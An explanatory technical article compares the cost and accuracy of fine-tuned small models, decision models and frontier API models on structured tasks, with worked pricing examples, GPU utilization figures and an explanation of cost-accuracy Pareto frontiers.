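# Cost and accuracy when a fine-tuned small model is compared with frontier API models on structured tasks

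## What is being compared, and on what kind of task?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It can write an answer to almost any request by repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the text and computing again. Much of the work that companies give these models, however, consists of structured inference tasks. In these tasks, the answer must take a form fixed in advance, such as one of a set of labels, a set of named fields, or a yes or no, so that another program can use it.

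A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and its owner usually sells access to it through an API, a service that other programs call over the internet. A small model has from a few hundred million to some tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and runs on a CPU or on one or two GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Without further training, the small model is usually less accurate on structured tasks. Evaluations measure how much of that gap closes after the small model is trained for one job, and how much each answer then costs. They often plot the results as a cost-accuracy frontier, the set of tested options that no other tested option improves on in cost or accuracy without being worse in the other.

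### Three tasks

*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha, describes a model that screens user-submitted content before it goes online. The model must accept or reject each piece of content based on whether it breaks the company's policy on pricing and payment transparency. Thousands of requests arrive each minute, and the model must answer each one within 200 milliseconds.

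In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave each model a whole commercial contract and asked for 26 fields in one reply. The contracts came from public filings with the US securities regulator and were each 10,000 to 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Some fields are dates or sums of money, some are choices from a closed list, such as whether a party may terminate for convenience, and some are whole clauses, such as the one on indemnity. For every field, the model had to return a short answer and the exact passage supporting it.

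A smaller task is to identify what someone wants from a voice assistant. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, built their version from MASSIVE, a public collection of requests to voice assistants in dozens of languages. The models receive each request as text, along with a list of five possible intents, such as setting an alarm. One intent is correct and the other four are picked at random from the rest of the collection's intents, so blind guessing scores 20%.

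In all of these tasks, the developer can define the possible answers before any input arrives. The Airbnb task has two possible answers and the intent task has five. The contract task is looser because a party's name can be any string in the document, but its schema, the list of fields and their types, is fixed.

A program can also score the answers. For a label, it only has to check for a match with the reference. For contracts, somebody has to choose matching rules, and the choice affects the scores. Lincoln and colleagues required an exact match for names and closed lists, but only an overlap with the lawyers' passage for clauses. They did not convert dates to a common format, so a correct date in an unexpected format earned credit only if its supporting quotation overlapped with the right passage.

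These tasks are also repetitive. The model answers the same question about different inputs, thousands of times a minute in Airbnb's case, so the one-time cost of preparing it is spread over many answers.

These properties favour a specialist model. Gibson and Elmalaha observe that small general models learn to handle a vast range of conversations, of which a task like theirs is a tiny part, and that without further training they often miss distinctions that matter for the task. Longer instructions help only up to a point, because some distinctions are easier to show in examples than to put into words. Training on examples of the task needs to add only a little to what the model already knows. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a small model at PayPal to sort records of programming sessions. They remark in *Our Own Jev* that the model already had nearly all its knowledge of language before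 they started, and that their training taught it something narrow and specific.

A question can be hard even when its answer has a fixed form. For example, "Is this mathematical proof correct?" is a yes-or-no question, but nobody should expect a few thousand labelled examples to teach a small model to answer it.

### Prompting a frontier model

To use a frontier model, a developer writes a prompt containing the instructions, the required format and the input. A zero-shot prompt has no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few inputs with their correct answers. Lincoln and colleagues tested their frontier models zero-shot, with a prompt that described only the output schema. Gibson and Elmalaha tried both a concise prompt of about 400 words and one of 2,700 words that included worked examples and common false alarms. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights (its parameters),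 so the developer has to include any information about the task in every request.

That affects the cost because API providers charge by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input. The frontier model that Weng and colleagues used cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 1,000 tokens of instructions and content and a 10-token answer costs 0.21 cents, nearly all of it for the input. Many providers discount prompt text that repeats across calls, and for this model the repeated part cost $0.20 per million tokens instead of $2. There is no fixed charge, so the bill grows in proportion to use.

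### Fine-tuning a small model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples of one task. The training program gives the model an input, computes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It does this for every example, often going through the whole set several times.

In full fine-tuning all the weights may change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is cheaper. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. Take one of them, $W$, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ with 4,096 rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with

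$$W' = W + BA$$

(up to a scaling factor). For $r = 16$, the value Weng and colleagues chose, $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as $W$. In their models, which have 4 and 27 billion parameters, the LoRA weights and a small added output layer made up under 1% of the total.

Brom and Weigang trained a model of 322 million parameters on 11,274 labelled requests in under two minutes on one GPU, and it then answered in about 12 milliseconds on a CPU. Lincoln and colleagues used much more hardware, serving their contract model, Olava Extract, on two H200s, which are data-centre GPUs. They call it small because its mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its total parameter count is higher than the label suggests, and all the parameters have to fit in the hardware's memory.

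Unlike API fees, the cost of running a model on one's own hardware is largely fixed. Gibson and Elmalaha note that a GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. An extra answer therefore adds almost nothing to the total cost until the machine reaches capacity, but each answer is expensive when traffic is low.

### Where the labels come from

Fine-tuning a model and testing it both require labelled examples, which people or language models can produce. For Lincoln and colleagues' test set, at least two lawyers reviewed each of the 24 contracts and a senior lawyer settled disagreements, producing 508 labels. This process is too slow and expensive for a large training set. For their training set, the team used a frontier model to generate labels and a panel of language models to filter them, which gave 89,517 labels.

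In this common arrangement, the frontier model labels the training data for the small model that will replace it. How much a test can show then depends on who labelled the test set. If lawyers labelled it, the small model can in principle score higher than the frontier model. Weng and colleagues used a frontier model's labels for both training and testing, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with that model, including its mistakes. Those mistakes may be fairly common. When they had two frontier models sort the same 500 sessions into 14 categories, the models agreed on only 75% of them.

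Test examples must also stay out of the training data, or a model can score well by memorizing them. Brom and Weigang removed 240 training requests that duplicated test requests word for word. In Weng and colleagues' test set, 56 of the 200 sessions looked identical to a training record after a script condensed them for the model, and accuracy was 1.5 to 3.8 points lower on the other 144.

### Decision models

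Since September 2026, developers have also been able to use decision models. A decision model takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer in one pass, without generating text. TypeSafe AI launched the first commercial one, Jev, in mid-September. *Laya, Jev and the Return of the Discriminative Model* (Maier, 2026) dates the release of Laya, an open counterpart by a developer in India, to 18 September.

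Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a real exchange in which Jev answered questions about a support ticket from a customer whose payouts kept failing and who had contractors to pay by Friday. Asked which of four teams should handle the ticket, Jev returned "billing" with probability 0.97. It put the probability that the customer needed a reply that day at 0.89, and the probability that the customer wanted a refund at 0.07. On a four-step scale from calm to angry, it gave "frustrated" a probability of 0.66. These questions cover the three types that TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists: a choice among options, the truth of a statement (which the company calls a "noul"), and a score on a scale.

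Maier calls Laya a classifier, which is fair, with one difference from the older sort. An ordinary classifier has one output per class built into its weights, so a new class means new training. A decision model receives its options as text with each request. Brom and Weigang write the computation as follows. For a text $s$, a question $q$ and options $o_1, \dots, o_k$ (together $O$), a single function $g$ gives every option a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

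$$z_j = g(s, q, o_j \mid O), \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} e^{z_l/T}}$$

Raising the constant $T$, the temperature, makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it makes them more extreme. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) explains that Laya's input contains a blank slot in front of each option. The network processes the question, options and text together, and a small scoring layer computes one number at each slot. TypeSafe AI has not published how Jev works or how large it is.

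Decision models do not fit neatly on one side of the comparison. Jev is available only through an API, and TypeSafe AI charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, puts the input price of ordinary language models at $0.20 to $10. Laya is a small model. Mukkunnoth (2026), in *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models with RL a Year Ago*, offers it in three versions of 322 to 421 million parameters, under a licence that lets anyone run and fine-tune them. The 322-million-parameter model that Brom and Weigang trained in under two minutes was one of these versions.

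Both developers advertise that their models cannot hallucinate. This is true only in the sense that the answer always comes from the list, and that answer can still be wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which a version of Laya was asked to pick the better of two chatbot replies, with each pair shown in both orders. On 1,037 of 1,500 pairs, it picked whichever reply came second both times, so its answers were valid but gave no information about the replies.

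According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe AI aims to train Jev to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Mukkunnoth promises calibrated probabilities for Laya too, but *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) notes that the documentation for one version says to treat its confidence as uncalibrated.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

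Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. It is the natural measure for the intent task, but it can be misleading when the answer is yes or no. Weng and colleagues tried to identify programming sessions without a model, using a crude rule that answered yes if the session touched any file or used an editing tool. Their reported percentages correspond to these counts for 200 sessions.

| | Rule answers yes | Rule answers no |
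|---|---|---|
| Reference label is yes | 53 true positives | 47 false negatives |
| Reference label is no | 6 false positives | 94 true negatives |

The accuracy is (53 + 94) / 200, or 73.5%. Precision is the share of the rule's yeses that are right, 53 of 59, or 90%. Recall is the share of the true yeses that the rule finds, 53 of 100. So the rule is seldom wrong when it says yes, and it misses almost half of what it should find. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

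$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Here it is 106/159, or 0.67, somewhat below the ordinary average of 0.71, because the harmonic mean leans towards the lower figure.

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, which is why people prefer F1 when yeses are rare. If one item in a hundred breaks a policy, a program that accepts everything has an accuracy of 99% and finds no violations. But F1 still depends on how common the yeses are. If the same rule, with the same error rates, were applied to 1,000 sessions of which only 100 were programming work, it would still find 53 of them, but with 54 false positives. Its precision would drop to 50% and its F1 to 0.51. F1 on one test set is therefore a poor guide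 to F1 on another with a different share of yeses.

F1 can be averaged across fields or classes in two ways. Macro-F1 computes a score for each field and takes the mean, so a rare field counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools the counts from all fields and computes a single score. Lincoln and colleagues report both because some of their 26 fields appear in nearly every contract and others in few. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when each item has exactly one right label and the model always gives exactly one, as in the intent task.

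F1 also weights false positives and false negatives equally, although one often matters more to the people who rely on the answers. On Airbnb's task, the frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of 0.88. A model with those two figures swapped would have the same F1, but Airbnb would much prefer it because a false positive there blocks legitimate content. If a model returns a probability, the developer can raise the threshold for rejection to get higher precision and lower recall. GPT-6.1 Sol returned only a verdict, so shifting the balance meant rewriting the prompt.

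## How is the cost of one answer measured?

A developer can work out what an API answer cost from the token counts that come back with it. OpenAI, for example, multiplies the number of tokens in each category by that category's price and adds up the results. With prices $p$ in dollars per million tokens and token counts $n$, one answer costs

$$c = \frac{p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{fresh}} + p_{\text{cached}}\,n_{\text{cached}} + p_{\text{out}}\,(n_{\text{reasoning}} + n_{\text{visible}})}{10^6}$$

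Fresh input is text that the provider processes from scratch. Cached input is text at the start of the prompt that the provider processed for an earlier request and kept. Reasoning tokens are the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. The customer usually can't read them but pays for them at the output price.

### A worked example

Suppose a company asks GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's frontier models, whether a piece of user content breaks a policy. The instructions take 3,600 tokens, roughly the length of Airbnb's longer prompt, and the content takes 400. The model reasons for 500 tokens and then writes a 20-token answer. The prices on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, as of September 2026, are $10 per million tokens for fresh input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. OpenAI halves its standard prices for requests sent through its Batch service, which suits jobs that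 can wait. In cents, the answer costs:

| | Tokens | Standard price | Instructions cached | Cached and in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3,600 | 3.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Content | 400 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning | 500 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Visible answer | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | 4,520 | 6.60 | 3.36 | 1.68 |

Caching cuts the bill almost in half here because nine-tenths of the input is the same in every request. It would save little on contract extraction, where most of the input is a new contract each time. At this price, a 50,000-token contract costs 50 cents in uncached input.

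Caching can also cost money. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store text in the cache, so the request that stores the instructions costs 7.50 cents instead of 6.60. The next request saves more than the extra 0.90 cents. But if requests are so infrequent that the provider deletes the stored text between them, each one costs 7.50 cents. A company like Airbnb can't use the batch discount because it needs its answers at once.

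With both discounts, reasoning makes up about three-quarters of the bill. The 500 tokens are an assumption, but reasoning normally takes a large share. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) split the costs of many benchmark runs by token type and found that, in the median run, reasoning accounted for 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens. The paper considers this inefficient when a task needs only retrieval, routing, formatting or a short answer, as many structured tasks do. Customers can reduce this spending by lowering the reasoning effort, an API setting that controls how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), the settings for OpenAI's reasoning models range from "none" to "max", but not every model offers all of them, and the lowest that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra is "low".

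OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra for fresh input, cached input and output. If it used the same number of tokens, its answer would cost 1.32 cents at the standard price, or 0.67 cents with caching. Processing the same 4,000 tokens with Jev, the decision model billed only for input, would cost 0.017 cents.

### Why a lower list price can mean a higher bill

Two models rarely use the same number of tokens, so the one with the lower list price can cost more to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on the same 12 tasks and ranked them by list price (the input and output prices added together) and by the actual bill. In 32% of the 336 comparisons (28 pairs of models on each of 12 tasks), the model with the lower list price cost more.

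An earlier version of the study, with nine tasks, found 55 reversals in 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. The later version covers agents, which take many turns to finish a task, so their cost also depends on the number of turns. The earlier rate is probably the better guide for a job with one request and one answer.

The rate also varies by task. In the nine-task version it was lowest for open-ended chat, at 10.7%, and highest for MMLU-Pro, at 32.1%. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, so it is the closest of the nine to a structured inference task. The visible answer can be very short, which leaves reasoning to decide the bill. Dividing each model's total by the 3,000 questions gives the cost of one answer:

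| Model | Input price ($ per million tokens) | Output price ($ per million tokens) | Cost per MMLU-Pro answer (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 14.00 | 1.17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 12.00 | 3.68 |
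| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 3.00 | 7.32 |

Gemini 3 Flash cost the most to run, despite having the third-lowest list price. It cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest reversal of list-price order in the study. That comparison is not quite fair, because Haiku ran with its extended reasoning switched off. But Gemini 3 Flash also cost six times as much as GPT-5.2, which was reasoning at high effort.

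One problem from AIME, a school mathematics competition, shows how this happens. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved it, with visible solutions of 562 and 586 tokens. GPT-5.2 also used 461 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. At $14 and $3 per million output tokens, the two solutions cost about 1.4 and 3.7 cents. To check whether reasoning was the general cause, Chen and colleagues recomputed every bill with reasoning tokens priced at zero. The average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. Some of the remaining reversals may come from the list-price measure, which weights input and output equally by adding their prices, although real requests don't use equal numbers of input and output tokens.

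The study set the models up to reason fully, but a developer who only wants a label would choose a lower effort where the API allows it. The reversal rate therefore does not predict the result for any particular job. Reversals do occur on structured output, however. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on function calling, where the model must return a function's name and arguments in a fixed format. It also found that models with lower token prices could cost more because they wrote more, so it gave each model a "profiled cost", the average cost per request calculated from observed token counts.

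Newer models with the same price per token can still differ in how many tokens they write per answer. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, which has the same price per token.

Small models can also use many tokens. On *OckBench* (2025), which measures how efficiently models reason, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 116,200 tokens per problem, while the 397-billion-parameter version averaged 26,200 and solved three times as many problems. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that models with public weights used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. A small model fine-tuned to return only a label avoids these extra tokens, which saves money in addition to its lower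 cost per token.

### Effort settings, defaults and repeated calls

Comparisons between models mix differences in price, training and settings. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, used one model and changed only the effort field in the request. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted 30 problems from AIME 2026, five times each with effort set to high and five times with the field left out. The average call cost 8.03 cents at high effort and 7.00 cents with the field left out, a difference of 1.03 cents (95% interval 0.20 to 1.97). The model got 139 of 150 answers right at high effort and 137 of 150 with the field left out. Moon detected no difference in accuracy, although the data are consistent with a gain of up to 4.7 percentage points.

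This result is puzzling because Anthropic documents high effort as the default for Sonnet 5, so the two requests should have been equivalent. The median costs per call were close, at 4.17 and 4.09 cents, so most of the gap came from the more expensive calls. Moon also always queued the explicit request first, and acknowledges that the design can't separate an effect of the setting from an effect of the order. These results don't justify concluding that stating the default explicitly raises the cost. A safer conclusion is that average costs over 150 calls can differ by 15% between nominally equivalent requests.

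Real changes in reasoning effort have much larger effects on cost. In a five-problem side test by Moon, GPT-5.4-mini cost 1.0 cent per call at low effort and 4.1 cents at high effort, and solved four problems at either setting. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 on programming tasks, and the typical cost per run rose from $0.12 at low effort to $0.56 at the maximum. Whether the extra reasoning improves accuracy depends on the task.

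The default reasoning effort also differs between models. According to the documentation that Moon collected in July 2026, it was medium for the GPT-5.6 models and high for Claude Fable 5, whose reasoning could not be turned off. Two models run at default settings may therefore use quite different amounts of reasoning, so a published cost is hard to interpret without the effort setting.

Even with everything fixed, the same request can cost very different amounts. When Chen and colleagues sent AIME problems to three models six times each, the longest run used on average 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the worst case 9.7 times as many. In Moon's test, one problem at high effort cost 0.06 cents on one call and 39 cents on another. Chen and colleagues also found that predicting cost from prompt length was hardly better than guessing the model's average cost every time.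 To estimate the cost of an answer, a developer has to send a representative sample of real requests and average their costs.

### The cost of one's own GPU

If a GPU rents for $P$ dollars an hour and produces $\Theta$ tokens per second, it produces $3600\,\Theta$ tokens in an hour. A million tokens then cost

$$C = \frac{P \times 10^6}{3600\,\Theta}$$

Choosing $\Theta$ is the hard part. Many cost calculators use the GPU's maximum throughput, $\Theta_{\max}$, but actual throughput also depends on how many tokens are requested. Utilization, $U = \Theta / \Theta_{\max}$, is the share of the maximum that actual traffic uses. The true cost is the calculator's figure divided by $U$, so at 10% utilization each token costs ten times as much as at full load.

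Maximum throughput is high because a GPU can work on many requests together. To produce the next token, it has to read the model's weights from memory, and a single read can serve every request in progress. With only one request in progress, most of the GPU's capacity goes unused. The standard monitoring tool can hide this because its "utilization" figure is the fraction of time the GPU is doing anything, which can be high even when the GPU is producing a few percent of the tokens it could.

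Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how cost changes with traffic. The hardware was a cloud machine with two H100s, which are data-centre GPUs, rented from Microsoft's Azure at $13.96 an hour. Patil tested three models:

- Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all 8 billion of its parameters for every token and ran on one GPU.
- Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token and also ran on one GPU.
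- Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion and needed both GPUs.

Patil tested each model at 16-bit and 8-bit precision, and ran each of these six configurations at 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 requests per second, for a total of 42 runs. Every request had 512 random input tokens and specified 256 output tokens. Patil measured 500 requests after 100 warm-up requests.

The cost ranged from $0.21 per million output tokens, for Qwen at 8-bit precision and full load, to $15.25, for Mixtral at 16-bit precision and one request per second. Within a single configuration, the cost at one request per second was 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost at full load. The table below shows some of the loads in between for Llama at 16-bit precision. The cost per 1,000 answers is based on 256 tokens per answer, and the last column gives the time within which 99% of requests received their first token.

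| Requests per second | $ per million output tokens | $ per 1,000 answers | Multiple of full-load cost | Wait for first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.60 | 1.95 | 24.4 | 0.05 s |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.08 s |
| 25 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.26 s |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.02 | 0.99 s |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 5.01 s |

The cost in the top row can be calculated with almost no need for an experiment. At one request per second, the GPU produces the roughly 255 tokens per second that the requests call for, and dividing the rent by that number gives $7.60 for any model. Llama and Qwen therefore cost the same in that row. The measurements were needed to find the load at which the GPU reaches capacity and how long requests then have to wait.

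Those waits rule out the lowest prices for many users. Patil calculated each configuration's cost if 99% of requests had to receive their first token within 300 milliseconds and later tokens at intervals of 50 milliseconds or less. The costs were 1.13 to 1.91 times the full-load figure. With a limit of 200 milliseconds, as at Airbnb, the 25-request row would fail too, and the highest acceptable rate in the table would be 10 requests per second.

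Patil checked whether the pattern depended on the set-up. He ran one configuration three times at each of four request rates, and the cost varied by at most 0.31% between repeats. Reusing a shared prompt opening, the self-hosted counterpart of an API's cached input, cut the cost by 20 to 22% at 100 requests per second but made no difference at 10 or fewer, where the GPU had spare capacity.

On the A100, an older GPU that rents for $3.67 an hour, the cost varied by a factor of 7.0 to 11.4 depending on load. At full load, Llama cost slightly more on the A100 than on the H100 ($0.35 versus $0.31), but at one request per second it cost about $4 on the A100 and $7.60 on the H100. Slower, cheaper hardware is therefore the better choice for light traffic. A decision model as small as Laya can run on a CPU alone.

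One request per second is about 2.6 million requests a month. Lower traffic is expensive mainly when answers have to come quickly. Consider a company with 100,000 documents a month to label. If it keeps one of these GPUs running all month for $5,100, each answer costs 5.1 cents, more than GPT-6 Astra cost in the cached example. If the documents can wait, the company can save them up, process them at full load and switch the machine off. With answers of the length Patil tested, that would cost about $8 plus the time it takes to start the machine.

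### Where the GPU becomes cheaper than the API

Patil compared these costs with the June 2026 list prices for output from three frontier models: $12 per million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $30 for GPT-5.5. At one request per second, Mixtral cost $15.25, more than Gemini and Claude but less than GPT-5.5. At five requests per second, it cost $3.16, less than all three. Patil puts the crossover between 1.5 and 2 requests per second. Llama and Qwen, at $7.60, were already cheaper than every API at the lowest rate tested, so their crossover is below that rate.

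That last result depends on Patil's decision to count the cost of only one of the machine's two GPUs, $6.98 an hour, when running Llama and Qwen. This assumes that somebody else was using the other GPU. A company that rents the whole machine and leaves the second GPU idle pays twice as much, about $15.20 per million tokens at one request per second. Its small model is then more expensive than Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly more expensive than Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the calculation uses Azure's on-demand price, and Patil notes that reserved or interruptible machines cost 30 to 70% of that.

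The API prices leave out discounts for cached input, batches and large contracts. These discounts would lower the API bill, so the GPU would need more traffic to compete. Patil expects including input tokens to have the same effect, since they are cheaper than output tokens, but this seems to be a mistake. The GPU figures are the whole rent, including the time spent reading prompts, divided by the number of output tokens. A comparable API figure would include the charge for 512 input tokens as well as the charge for 256 output tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $2 per million input tokens, then costs $16 per million output tokens instead of $12. A 50% batch discount would bring this down to $8, close to Llama's $7.60.

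Cost per output token is a problematic measure for structured tasks because the input is often far longer than the output. When Patil switched to prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024, the cost per output token at 25 requests per second rose to 2.4–2.7 times its earlier level. The imbalance is even greater when a model extracts a short list of fields from a 50,000-token contract. Dollars per thousand answers, at a stated rate of traffic, is a better measure for such work and allows a direct comparison with an API.

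The comparison also depends on which API model is the baseline. A company that has fine-tuned Llama to match a frontier model on its task can fairly compare the cost of running Llama on a GPU with the frontier model's API price. If an unmodified small model would be accurate enough, the fair baseline is the price of a hosted small model, which is well under a dollar per million tokens.

### Borrowing a hosted price

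Evaluators can use those hosted prices to estimate cost without measuring throughput. They multiply the number of tokens their fine-tuned model uses by what a provider charges per token for the base model it was trained from. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) does this for Occamy-1.0, a model for multi-step office work trained from the public model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team ran Occamy-1.0 on its own hardware but priced the tokens at the cheapest hosted offer for the base model, $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens. On average over four benchmarks, a task cost 5.8 cents, compared with 78.6 cents for the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

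Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number, so each token takes the same computation as before. The Accio Team applied the same prices to six models of this size, which means any difference in cost among the six comes from the number of tokens they used. The team also warns that the result is "not complete deployment total cost of ownership".

Using the hosted price as a shortcut leaves out utilization. A provider can charge $0.70 because many customers use the same weights and together keep the GPUs busy. A company with its own fully fine-tuned weights has only its own traffic. Patil's figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B give a rough idea of the error, since that model is similar in size to the one behind Occamy-1.0. For requests with 512 input and 256 output tokens, the hosted price works out at $0.80 per million output tokens. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100 cost $7.60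 per million at one request per second, about $0.81 at 10 and $0.41 at 25. The hosted price would therefore be less than a ninth of the cost at the lowest rate, about right at 10 requests per second and too high at 25.

LoRA weakens the objection somewhat. A provider can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply each customer's added weights as requests arrive, so customers with different fine-tuned models can share a GPU. If a provider offers this service, a price near that of the base model becomes realistic.

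### What the figures leave out

Neither the API formula nor the GPU formula includes the cost of preparing and maintaining a model. For a fine-tuned model, preparation includes the labels, the training runs and the engineers' time. Afterward, someone has to keep the server working, watch for a drop in accuracy and retrain the model when the policy or the inputs change. API users don't have to maintain a server, but they still have to write and test prompts, and test them again when the provider replaces the model.

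Failed calls are a smaller item and an easy one to include. If a reply doesn't fit the required format, the program has to ask again and pay again. When a fraction $f$ of calls fail independently and the program retries until one succeeds, the expected cost of a usable answer is

$$\frac{c}{1-f}$$

so a failure rate of 5% adds about 5% to the bill, and one of 20% adds a quarter. Moon kept wrong and unusable answers in the total and divided it by the number of correct ones, which gave 8.67 cents per correct answer for Sonnet 5 with explicit high effort and 7.66 cents with the field omitted. This is fairer than dropping the failures. It still treats a wrong answer as nothing worse than a wasted fee, whereas a company that acts on the answer may lose far more than that.

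The cost of requests that a system declines to answer can also go uncounted. Agarwal and colleagues built a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it, or to none if all seem likely to fail. It declined 9% of requests, and they counted each of these as free in the average cost they reported. As they explain, the system that made the request may then ask the user for clarification or try the most expensive model anyway, neither of which is free.

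## How is a cost-accuracy frontier drawn and read?

An operating point is one model in one configuration (prompt, reasoning effort, hardware and so on), with its measured cost and accuracy. Each operating point is a dot on a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and the best options are towards the upper left. To find the cost-accuracy frontier, an evaluator sorts the points from cheapest to most expensive and keeps each one that is more accurate than every cheaper one.

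*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides data for an example. It tested how well 13 configurations of AI agents rank laboratory experiments by their likely outcome. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. These runs take hours and cost far more than assigning a label, but the procedure is the same.

| Configuration | Cost per run ($) | Score | Best score at a lower cost | On the frontier |
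|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.22 | 0.254 | – | Yes |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.64 | 0.239 | 0.254 | No |
| HY4-Preview | 1.67 | 0.245 | 0.254 | No |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 3.51 | 0.315 | 0.254 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.26 | 0.227 | 0.315 | No |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 4.61 | 0.296 | 0.315 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 9.59 | 0.431 | 0.315 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9.80 | 0.393 | 0.431 | No |
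| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.55 | 0.308 | 0.431 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.11 | 0.478 | 0.431 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.42 | 0.421 | 0.478 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.44 | 0.424 | 0.478 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 65.91 | 0.409 | 0.478 | No |

The evaluator then joins the four remaining points as a staircase. From each point, a line runs horizontally to the cost of the next point and then straight up to it. The height of the staircase at any cost is the best score that a single tested configuration reached for that much money or less. With $8 to spend on each run, the best score is Doubao's 0.315, because the next step up costs $9.59. *JIT-Agent* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds AI agents, includes such a plot, with the area below the staircase shaded.

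### Domination

Let operating point $i$ have cost $c_i$ and accuracy $a_i$. Point $j$ dominates point $i$ if

$$c_j \le c_i \quad\text{and}\quad a_j \ge a_i,$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. The frontier is the set of points that no other tested point dominates. Most papers call it the Pareto frontier, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In the table, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort dominates the same model at maximum effort, which costs seven times as much and scores slightly lower.

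Domination doesn't rank the points on the frontier against each other. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scores nearly twice as high as DeepSeek but costs 110 times as much. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) point out in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* that a frontier can't settle the choice between a cheap, error-prone model and an expensive, accurate one. That choice depends on the price of error, which is how much money a wrong answer costs whoever relies on it.

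A point can also be on the frontier and be useless, because the cheapest point is always on it, however bad its answers are, unless another point costs the same and is more accurate. *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of speeding up a 7-billion-parameter model, partly by measurement and partly by simulation. One method stored the model's working memory in a crude 8-bit format. The model then ran at normal speed or better but got 0 of 200 school mathematics problems right. It was still on the frontier of quality and latency because nothing else was as fast, so Tumkur and colleagues had to set a minimum quality to exclude it.

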